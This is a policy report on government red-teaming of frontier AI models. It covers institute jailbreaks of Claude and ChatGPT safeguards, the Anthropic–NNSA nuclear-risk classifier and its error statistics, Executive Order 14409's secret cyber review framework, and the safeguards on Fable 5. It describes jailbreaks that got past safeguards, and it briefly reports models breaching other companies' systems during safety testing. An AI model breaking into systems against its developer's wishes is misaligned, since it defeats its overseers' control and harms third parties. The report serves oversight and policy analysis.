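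An unprotected version of the model also helps testers score answers. In 2024, UK AISI used harmless science questions to estimate whether a jailbreak made Sonnet less capable. With an unprotected version, testers can make the dangerous request directly and compare the answer with the one they get through the safeguards. Anthropic reported that such versions let testers score harmful answers more precisely and measure the model's capabilities.

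More time has a similar effect. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work can go deeper and yield more than a single evaluation before launch, and Anthropic found that testers who keep working on a system uncover more complex flaws. The institutes' 2024 reports support this. The institutes improved a model's results by repairing their own tools, and they cited the short period of access as a reason for caution. This is better evidence than the companies' general praise because the institutes had no product to defend and their complaints concerned measurable results.

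Nobody has published a controlled comparison, in which equally skilled teams attack the same safeguards for the same length of time but with different access. The closest is an unplanned comparison from the ChatGPT Agent launch. OpenAI had also recruited 16 researchers with relevant doctorates, who submitted 110 attacks. VentureBeat reported that 16 of these exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and contrasted the researchers' work with UK AISI's access to the system's internal reasoning and the text of its policies. UK AISI's seven attacks were universal, which makes them potentially more serious than attacks that work for one request. But the institute's staff specialised in jailbreaks, so their skill may explain the result as well as their access does.

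How much access testers need also depends on how good the safeguards are. Public jailbreaks were enough to get past Sonnet's safeguards in 2024, and design documents would have added little to the finding that they were weak. Inside information becomes more valuable once the obvious attacks fail. Anthropic also runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It found that they bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

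### Missed flaws and launch dates

The institutes wrote the 2024 reports and included low scores, margins of error and faults in their own methods. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the detailed accounts of the 2025 tests and published them on 12 September. Each company chose which flaws to describe. In a short notice on 25 September, NIST said CAISI's research had led to "concrete security improvements", but it added no findings of its own.

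Both companies were promoting cooperation as a model for the industry, so they had an interest in showing that it works. But OpenAI also admitted that outsiders had found a way to take over its customers' sessions in a product already on sale, and it had little reason to invent such an embarrassing flaw. It is reasonable to believe that the flaws were real and that the companies repaired many of them.

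It is harder to say how much safer the products became. OpenAI gave a success rate for one attack and a rough count of UK AISI's reports. Anthropic gave no counts or rates and usually credited "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what. Both companies also used other testers, so the improvement was not the institutes' work alone. OpenAI put more than 5,000 hours into testing its biological safeguards across three campaigns. It did report UK AISI's view that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger.

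No one knows how many flaws all the testers missed. One way to estimate the number is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. The less the lists overlap, the more flaws probably remain. Neither company published such a comparison. The tests before launch did miss some flaws, because the two that CAISI found were in the released version of ChatGPT Agent. Microsoft's own team judged GPT-5's safety profile to be among the strongest of any OpenAI model, but an outside tester told CyberScoop that a security scan had placed it far behind other models. That scan did not cover the biological safeguards that UK AISI had examined.

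The published accounts also do not show whether a finding ever delayed a launch. OpenAI patched UK AISI's seven universal attacks before it released ChatGPT Agent, but did not say whether the repairs changed the release date. Anthropic did not mention a delay in its September post. For Sonnet in 2024, the institutes shared initial findings before release and later reported that the model's safeguards had failed against most attacks. If the initial findings already included those failures, Anthropic released the model despite them.

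## A nuclear-risk filter built with a US nuclear agency

Government testers who jailbroke Claude or ChatGPT in 2025 could show the company's engineers what had gone wrong, but nuclear weapons specialists often cannot, because the details that make an answer dangerous may be classified. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 the company announced the result, a classifier that flags suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons.

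### Tests in a top-secret environment

The formal partnership began in February 2024. That April, NNSA staff began to red-team Claude 3 Sonnet, attacking it to find its weaknesses, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They wanted to know whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing weapons. A pilot programme that ran until February 2025 extended the work to the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predecessor of the model that the American and British institutes tested together.

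The agency ran Claude in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. On an ordinary commercial service, a tester's questions travel to the company's servers, so a question that drew on classified knowledge would leak it. In a secure environment, specialists can ask such questions and judge the answers without showing either to the company.

Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at NNSA, told Axios that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce output that posed nuclear or radiological risks. The White House had recently asked for classified tests of this kind in a national security memorandum. The Department of Energy said in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that it and NNSA were leading work to understand and reduce the risks. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA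 published what the testers found.

Even Anthropic received little detail from NNSA. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company disclosed that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and that NNSA gave it only "high-level metrics and guidance". The same card describes ten biological evaluations, with scores for most of them. Anthropic's managers can therefore examine the biological evidence themselves when deciding whether to release a model, but they have to trust the agency's summary on nuclear weapons.

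### How each side kept its secrets

NNSA's specialists knew which information would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but they could not share the classified parts with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic had promised to protect the data of its model's users around the world. Handing over its records would have let a national security agency read the private conversations of these users, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

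The company could not safely solve the problem by collecting public information about weapons either. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never saw a classified document. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on Princeton's CITP Blog, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. If a company assembled a detailed answer key to test its model's nuclear knowledge, the key might fall under the same law.

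Anthropic described how the two sides got round this:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. Drawing on those tests, the agency compiled a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see.
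3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from example prompts that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated synthetic test cases, some worrying and some harmless, each with a label. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
5. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the labels. The company then refined the classifier and the two sides repeated the cycle.

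The second step works because sharing a warning sign usually reveals less than sharing the secret behind it. A customs service can tell airline staff which behaviour to report without revealing the intelligence behind it. The last step also protects secrets, because a specialist can mark a label as wrong without explaining why. Nobody outside Anthropic had to read a real user's messages.

However, the engineers can't train the classifier to look for a danger that is too secret to put on the list, and if NNSA tells them only that a label is wrong, they have to guess why. Anthropic considered the gap between a security agency and a private company harder to overcome than any of the technical problems.

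### The results, and the trouble with rare events

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful cases, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and corrected the error in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Anthropic did not publish how many harmful and harmless cases it used, but we can estimate the split from its percentages. All the errors were missed harmful cases, so the 5.2% of harmful cases that the classifier missed are the same cases as the 3.8% of all cases it got wrong. That means about 73% of the test cases were harmful. A set of 300 would have roughly 219 harmful cases and 81 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the harmful ones.

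A perfect score on only 81 harmless conversations doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent. By a common statistical rule, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which here is 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 27 would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81.

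Anthropic also did not say whether the final scores came from new cases or from ones its staff had already used to refine the classifier. If the cases were reused, the scores are probably higher than the classifier would get on new ones.

A false-positive rate of even 1% would be a serious problem in real use, because hardly anyone who talks to Claude is trying to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose that the classifier reads a million conversations and that ten of them are real attempts. (Both numbers are invented for the example.) At a detection rate of 94.8%, it catches nine or ten of the attempts. The number of false alarms depends on the other 999,990 conversations:

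| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.03% |

If *h* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)). When *h* is tiny, even a small *f* can make most flags wrong. In Anthropic's test, *h* was about 0.73, so a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would still have been right in more than 99% of its flags. In the invented example, more than 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be wrong.

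For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. By the same rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to be confident of that rate, far more than NNSA's specialists could check by hand. A test with a few hundred synthetic cases can show that a classifier recognises the content it is meant to flag, but not that the number of false alarms will be manageable.

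The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does with a flag. If staff review it, they spend time on it and read a stranger's conversation. If the system blocks the answer, a student may not get help with nuclear engineering coursework, an example Anthropic gives of excessive caution. Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, but it then misses more real attempts at misuse. For the new classifiers on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic prioritized broad coverage so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later.

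### What happened in real use

By the time of the announcement in August 2025, Anthropic was running the nuclear classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier had previously flagged no harmless conversations, but when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

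A second system, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes. It reviews several flagged conversations together, which provides context that a single conversation may lack. A second check like this is a good way to handle the problem of rare events. In the example above, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a review that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept every real attempt would reduce 1,000 false alarms to ten. About half of the remaining flags would be real.

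Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches dangerous conversations in use comes from its own red-teamers, who set it off during routine tests with deliberately worrying prompts. They did not know it was on and had not written their prompts with it in mind, which made this a fairer test than the synthetic one. But they were still employees imitating an attacker. Anthropic did not report catching a real attacker, and it published no figures for flags, false alarms or misses in live traffic.

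NNSA had checked the labels on synthetic cases, but once the classifier went live, Anthropic's staff also had to decide which real conversations were harmless. Judging questions about the news takes no secret knowledge, though judging a borderline technical conversation might. The people best able to assess those conversations work at NNSA, which is not supposed to see users' data.

### Other developers, and the dispute of 2026

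Anthropic hoped its partnership would be a "blueprint" that any developer could follow with NNSA. It promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The forum now has a programme on nuclear risks, described in *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, in which member companies and outside experts develop shared methods for assessing and reducing them. No other developer appears to have announced a classifier built this way with NNSA. Some may have adopted the method without announcing it, since the forum releases material on nuclear risks only after experts have reviewed it. Anthropic's code alone would not be enough for another developer, because every company has different users and a different model, and the agency's specialists would have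 to find time to check each new classifier.

Anthropic's relationship with the government soon became much worse. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute was still affecting agencies in June, when parts of the NSA lost access to an Anthropic model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

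The outcome of the Department of Energy's review does not seem to be public. Anthropic could keep running the existing classifier without NNSA, because it built the classifier and runs it on its own traffic. Updating it would be harder. NNSA's specialists may find new kinds of dangerous conversation as models improve, and without their help Anthropic would have no new indicators and no official check on its changes.

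Anthropic's approach may be changing. In February 2026 it still treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category when setting its danger thresholds. The summary of findings in its June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous AI, but has no nuclear heading. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company was advertising in July for analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. New staff could take over some judgements about live conversations, but they could not replace an agency with access to classified weapons knowledge.

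### Can anyone else check the filter?

Outside researchers cannot find out whether the indicators are sensible or too broad, or whether NNSA's specialists overlooked something. Sending test prompts doesn't help much either, because a researcher might never learn which ones the classifier had flagged. Anthropic's own red-teamers did not notice it was there. The agency that checked the results had also helped to build the classifier, so nobody independent can vouch for it.

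The argument for keeping the indicators secret is that publishing them would defeat their purpose. Someone who knew the list could phrase questions to avoid it, and the list might also show which knowledge specialists consider most important. The Frontier Model Forum says it is cautious for a related reason, because publications about AI and nuclear threats can spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. This concern seems reasonable, since the government decided that Phillips's student design was too dangerous to circulate even though it was an arrangement of public facts.

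This is a convincing argument for keeping the indicators and the test cases secret, but it is much less convincing for the other things Anthropic has not published. It would not help anyone build a weapon to know how many harmless cases were in the test, what share of live flags turned out to be false, or whether the final test used new cases. The figures would at least let outsiders judge whether the classifier was sending reviewers too many false alarms.

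Specialists with security clearances who had not worked on the classifier could check the secret part. They could write and run their own test cases and publish only the error rates. Anthropic already accepts a limited version of this in other areas. It explained in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it withholds some sensitive results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the public but gives its complete assessment to outside testing partners. On nuclear weapons, however, that assessment can contain only what NNSA has been willing to tell the company.

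## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA director judges whether developers' models are capable enough at cyber operations to need early government review. Both the tests and the threshold are classified. This puts developers in a position similar to Anthropic's when it built its nuclear filter and had to rely on an agency that could not tell it everything. The order is public and five pages long, but the White House has refused to publish the seven-page framework that officials wrote to carry it out.

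### The text of the order

Much of the order concerns defending existing computer systems. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with unreleased models. It gave three departments 60 days to design a test and a procedure around it: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

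The test is a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments also had to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order contains neither the threshold figure nor a description of the tasks. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

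Before designating a model, the NSA director has to consult the national cyber director (the head of ONCD), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order does not require any of them to agree.

The order does not mention CAISI. It mentions CAISI's parent body, NIST, once, as one of the bodies that the three departments must consult while they design the benchmark and the framework. NIST is not on the shorter list of those the NSA director consults about designating models. CAISI, which has plenty of experience testing commercial AI, can therefore advise on the rules but has no guaranteed say in which models are designated.

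The departments had to design the procedure, a voluntary framework, with AI developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The access comes with conditions that protect the developer. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists five kinds: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Officials would presumably have to limit who sees the model, protect it from hackers and from disloyal or careless employees, respect the company's ownership of its technology, and not disclose what they learn.

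The order's list also includes the word "use", which could mean a separate limit on what agencies may do with a model besides testing it. Such a limit would matter because an agency that tests a model with strong hacking skills may well want to use it. Three days after signing the order, the president issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The research service also pointed out that concentrating sensitive details of companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

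The clause at the end of Section 3 that withholds authority for mandatory licensing limits only that section. Under the order's general provisions, departments keep the powers other laws give them, including the export-control powers that the government used against two Anthropic models ten days after the signing. The general provisions also state that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company that thought an agency had mishandled its model would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a binding agreement.

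### A release calendar

The government's 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public gets it. The order's wording is "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and the word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. News reports often shorten this to 30 days "before release", which hides the difference. For an invented launch in early 2027, the dates could fall like this:

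| Date | Step | Timing under the order |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether its model is covered | At any time during development |
| 25 January | The NSA director designates the model | No deadline |
| 1 February | Government access begins | At most 30 days before the next step |
| 3 March | Trusted partners receive the model | The developer's planned date |
| 31 March | General release | No date and no minimum gap |

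In this example, government access begins 58 days before general release. If the 30 days were counted back from general release instead, access would begin on 1 March, only two days before the trusted partners get the model.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five and still comply with the order. Even the full period has only 21 federal working days in this calendar, because of weekends and a public holiday. That is enough for some useful work. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report, including a round of repairs. But UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 lasted months, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the review period might be too short to identify some risks.

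The order leaves several timing problems unresolved. A slow designation could delay a launch or reduce the time for testing. The period of government access is also counted back from the date the developer *plans* to give its partners the model, and it is unclear whether access continues if that date slips. If a developer released a model to everyone at once, there would be no partner release to count back from.

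### How the order came about

The administration had started to change course in May, when the Department of Commerce announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails in order to beat China.

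The president was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. The White House withdrew it when technology leaders had already assembled for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a client briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The president signed a revised text twelve days later.

One change shortened the review from the 90 days officials had contemplated to 30, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq. In the calendar above, a 90-day review before release to trusted partners would have to begin on 3 December 2026 instead of 1 February 2027. Developers often replace their best models within months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of the time in which a model leads the field.

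In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, saying that such "government overreach" would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order opens by promising not to stifle the industry through "overly burdensome regulation".

Its legal basis was still under discussion after the abandoned ceremony. In a draft dated 24 May, ONCD discusses legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The government has since cited that draft as its record of the framework's legal authority and has declined to release it.

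### What is known of the August framework

Officials and companies worked out the details over the next two months. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the two sides were negotiating. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The final document is dated 31 July, a day before the deadline. The White House announced on 3 August that it was complete, and officials went through it with invited companies the next day.

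Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model is one that the developer controls and does not release for public download. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

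During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employee access. Axios did not specify whether these are government employees or the developer's own. Limits on government staff would protect the company's secrets, while limits on company staff would stop a developer from using its best model internally for up to a month. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This should make the results more reliable, but a nearly finished product may have to wait for the review.

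Excluding open models makes some practical sense. A developer can give a closed model to the government, then to partners, then to everyone, but it cannot control who uses an open model once people have downloaded it. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. But an open model could still be tested before release, and a mistake would be harder to undo than with a closed model. The day after the meetings, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including open models.

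The White House has not published a list of participants. An article posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them (*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). But a company could attend a briefing without committing to anything. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the White House did not announce any agreements after the meeting. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says the invited companies "may choose to participate".

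The testing framework is separate from the later "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September after a meeting with the president. Duball describes the commitment in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and companies' internal controls. Signing it does not show that a company has joined the testing framework.

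### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would be useful for only weeks, because new models were already going through the secret review.

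The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who received them from the non-profit, found almost everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October ONCD declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

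ONCD had to describe the records it withheld. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the resulting index. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages: the seven-page framework, the seven-page draft order of 24 May, and 28 messages to AI developers. The messages identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. ONCD said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

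These descriptions suggest that developers submit lists of customers and the government replies with the names it has cleared. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September. The earliest came more than five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules.

The government's reasons for secrecy have also shifted. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that even when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which implied that the framework was not classified. But in October the government withheld it partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects properly classified information. Either the document had classified parts all along or officials classified it later.

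The government also relied on Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, among other things. Courts are usually reluctant to let an agency use that protection for a final policy it is already applying, and the White House had called the framework complete. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds. The government does not appear to have published an official version of the framework by early December 2026.

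Defenders of secrecy cited by The Daily Signal pointed to national security and said the document was still evolving. National security is a convincing reason to withhold the benchmark, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and escape review, and the tasks might also give attackers ideas. It is a much weaker reason to withhold rules on access, storage and confidentiality. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal: "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Officials could also publish the document while it is still evolving, since agencies often publish rules and revise them later.

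### The NSA's double role

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director then decides which models meet the threshold. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this concentrates authority without any outside check, so nobody with the right technical knowledge can catch errors. If the benchmark were too easy, the government would request models that pose little danger. If it were too hard, or tested the wrong skills, a dangerous model could reach the public without early review. A developer might not notice either mistake. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria. It also warned that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

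One reason to give the NSA this job is that its staff know how intelligence services break into networks, including by methods that civilian testers have never seen. The director also has to consult other officials, and the framework reportedly brings several of them into the review. But they all work for the same administration, and the director can ignore their advice. Consultation may catch some mistakes, but it is not equivalent to having a second team run its own tests.

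Liu's remedy is to bring in independent assessors who already have security clearances. The Department of Defense would choose them from the federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work for government sponsors. Liu suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement follows FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services.

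This would protect the assessors well from pressure by developers. They would be less independent of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors some of these centres. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark was flawed. Even so, a second group of specialists could find technical errors that the NSA had missed, which would be better than having no outside check.

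Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The delay would depend on when the assessors worked. Suppose they needed ten days. If they worked alone at the start of the 30 days, the other reviewers would have 20 left. If they had to finish before the 30 days began, trusted partners in the calendar above would get the model on 13 March instead of 3 March. If they worked in parallel with the NSA, there might be no delay, though the developer's engineers would have to support two teams at once. Assessors could also check the benchmark between launches, without delaying any model.

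### Who gets the model first

A trusted partner with early access to a covered model can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool, and may also get ahead of its competitors. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework might create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models first. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for choosing between two banks or two software companies that both want it. It was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify, which mattered more once American officials asked to test models before Britain did.

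Developers also have unequal access to the framework. Three large companies commented on a draft of rules that their smaller competitors have not been allowed to read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fears that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) presented the framework as favouring established companies. Many smaller developers have models too weak to fall under the framework, so the secrecy may affect them little until they catch up.

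Protect Democracy fears a more political kind of favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it accuses the administration of using regulatory power to play companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Without published criteria, an outsider could not tell whether a refusal was made on security grounds or as a punishment.

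The government says the names come from confidential customer lists. Such lists are commercially sensitive, and thieves could use a public list of organisations with access to a powerful hacking tool to decide where to steal it. These are reasons to withhold the names, but officials could still publish the criteria. Liu proposes that NIST do so, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, and base the criteria on the function an organisation performs. Such criteria might admit any company that runs part of the electricity grid and can keep the model secure. Companies could then judge whether they qualified, and unsuccessful applicants would know what to dispute.

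### A threshold for hacking only

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service listed narrow criteria as a possible gap in the order. It also saw federal policy continuing to shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

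The purpose of early access makes the narrow scope easier to defend. A bank that gets a hacking model a month before criminals do can use the time to repair its software, but a month's notice would do much less to protect a city from a new disease. CAISI's agreements with developers and UK AISI's tests of biological safeguards also cover some of the remaining risks. The phrase "national security risks" in the reported definition could extend the framework beyond hacking, but it is unclear what the phrase adds, because the order ties "covered frontier model" to the cyber benchmark.

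Capability tests can also miss the risk that a model will break into a network against its developer's wishes. Nolan reported that in the week of the August meetings, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network when told to. To assess whether it would do so against its developer's wishes, testers need to watch how it behaves when it has a different task and an opportunity to break in.

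### Whether a company can refuse

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has defended the voluntary approach, warning against overregulation and calling for closer collaboration with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). A company that declined to take part would not violate the order.

The briefing on Mondaq suggested that participation could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ropes & Gray described a slower process, in which voluntary schemes with many participants become the expected standard of care. After an incident, a developer that had skipped the review would have to explain why it did so when its competitors had taken part.

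There is some evidence of pressure on developers. In June, before the framework existed, the White House publicly urged Meta to join other developers in submitting its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*), though the agreement may have been with CAISI rather than under the order. The export controls on Anthropic's models that month gave every developer a reason to stay on good terms with officials, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode might affect companies' compliance. In the weeks that followed, OpenAI accepted a launch in which the government approved customers one by one.

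None of this proves that a refusal would bring retaliation, and companies also have their own reasons to take part. The best test would be a developer that openly declined a review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known, but the public might not recognise one because the threshold and most designations are secret.

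## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: tested, launched, withdrawn and restored

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a few selected companies instead of releasing it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that human experts had examined for decades, and combine several flaws into a complete attack without help. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme, partners used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could exploit them.

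The company consulted American security agencies about who should take part. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and finance companies, and that Anthropic then added about 40 software companies in consultation with the agencies. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access, so Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

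Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* reported that the additions damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before the next model came out.

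### One model, two products

Anthropic released that model on 9 June in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) illustrates the capabilities the safeguards had to contain. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable generally available model.

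Fable 5's cyber safeguards screen requests in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate classifier uses the probe's output to help determine whether to block the conversation. If it is blocked, on most of Anthropic's products Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic expected safeguards of all kinds to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that its staff could investigate jailbreaks.

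### The tests before launch

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. It does not say how many of those hours the US government contributed. The system card names no American agency among the testers of the cyber safeguards, although it leaves one partner anonymous.

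UK AISI received the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long attack. The institute was still testing and improving its method when Anthropic released Fable 5. It warned that these times do not show how robust the safeguards are compared with those on other models, because the testing window was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to longer tasks.

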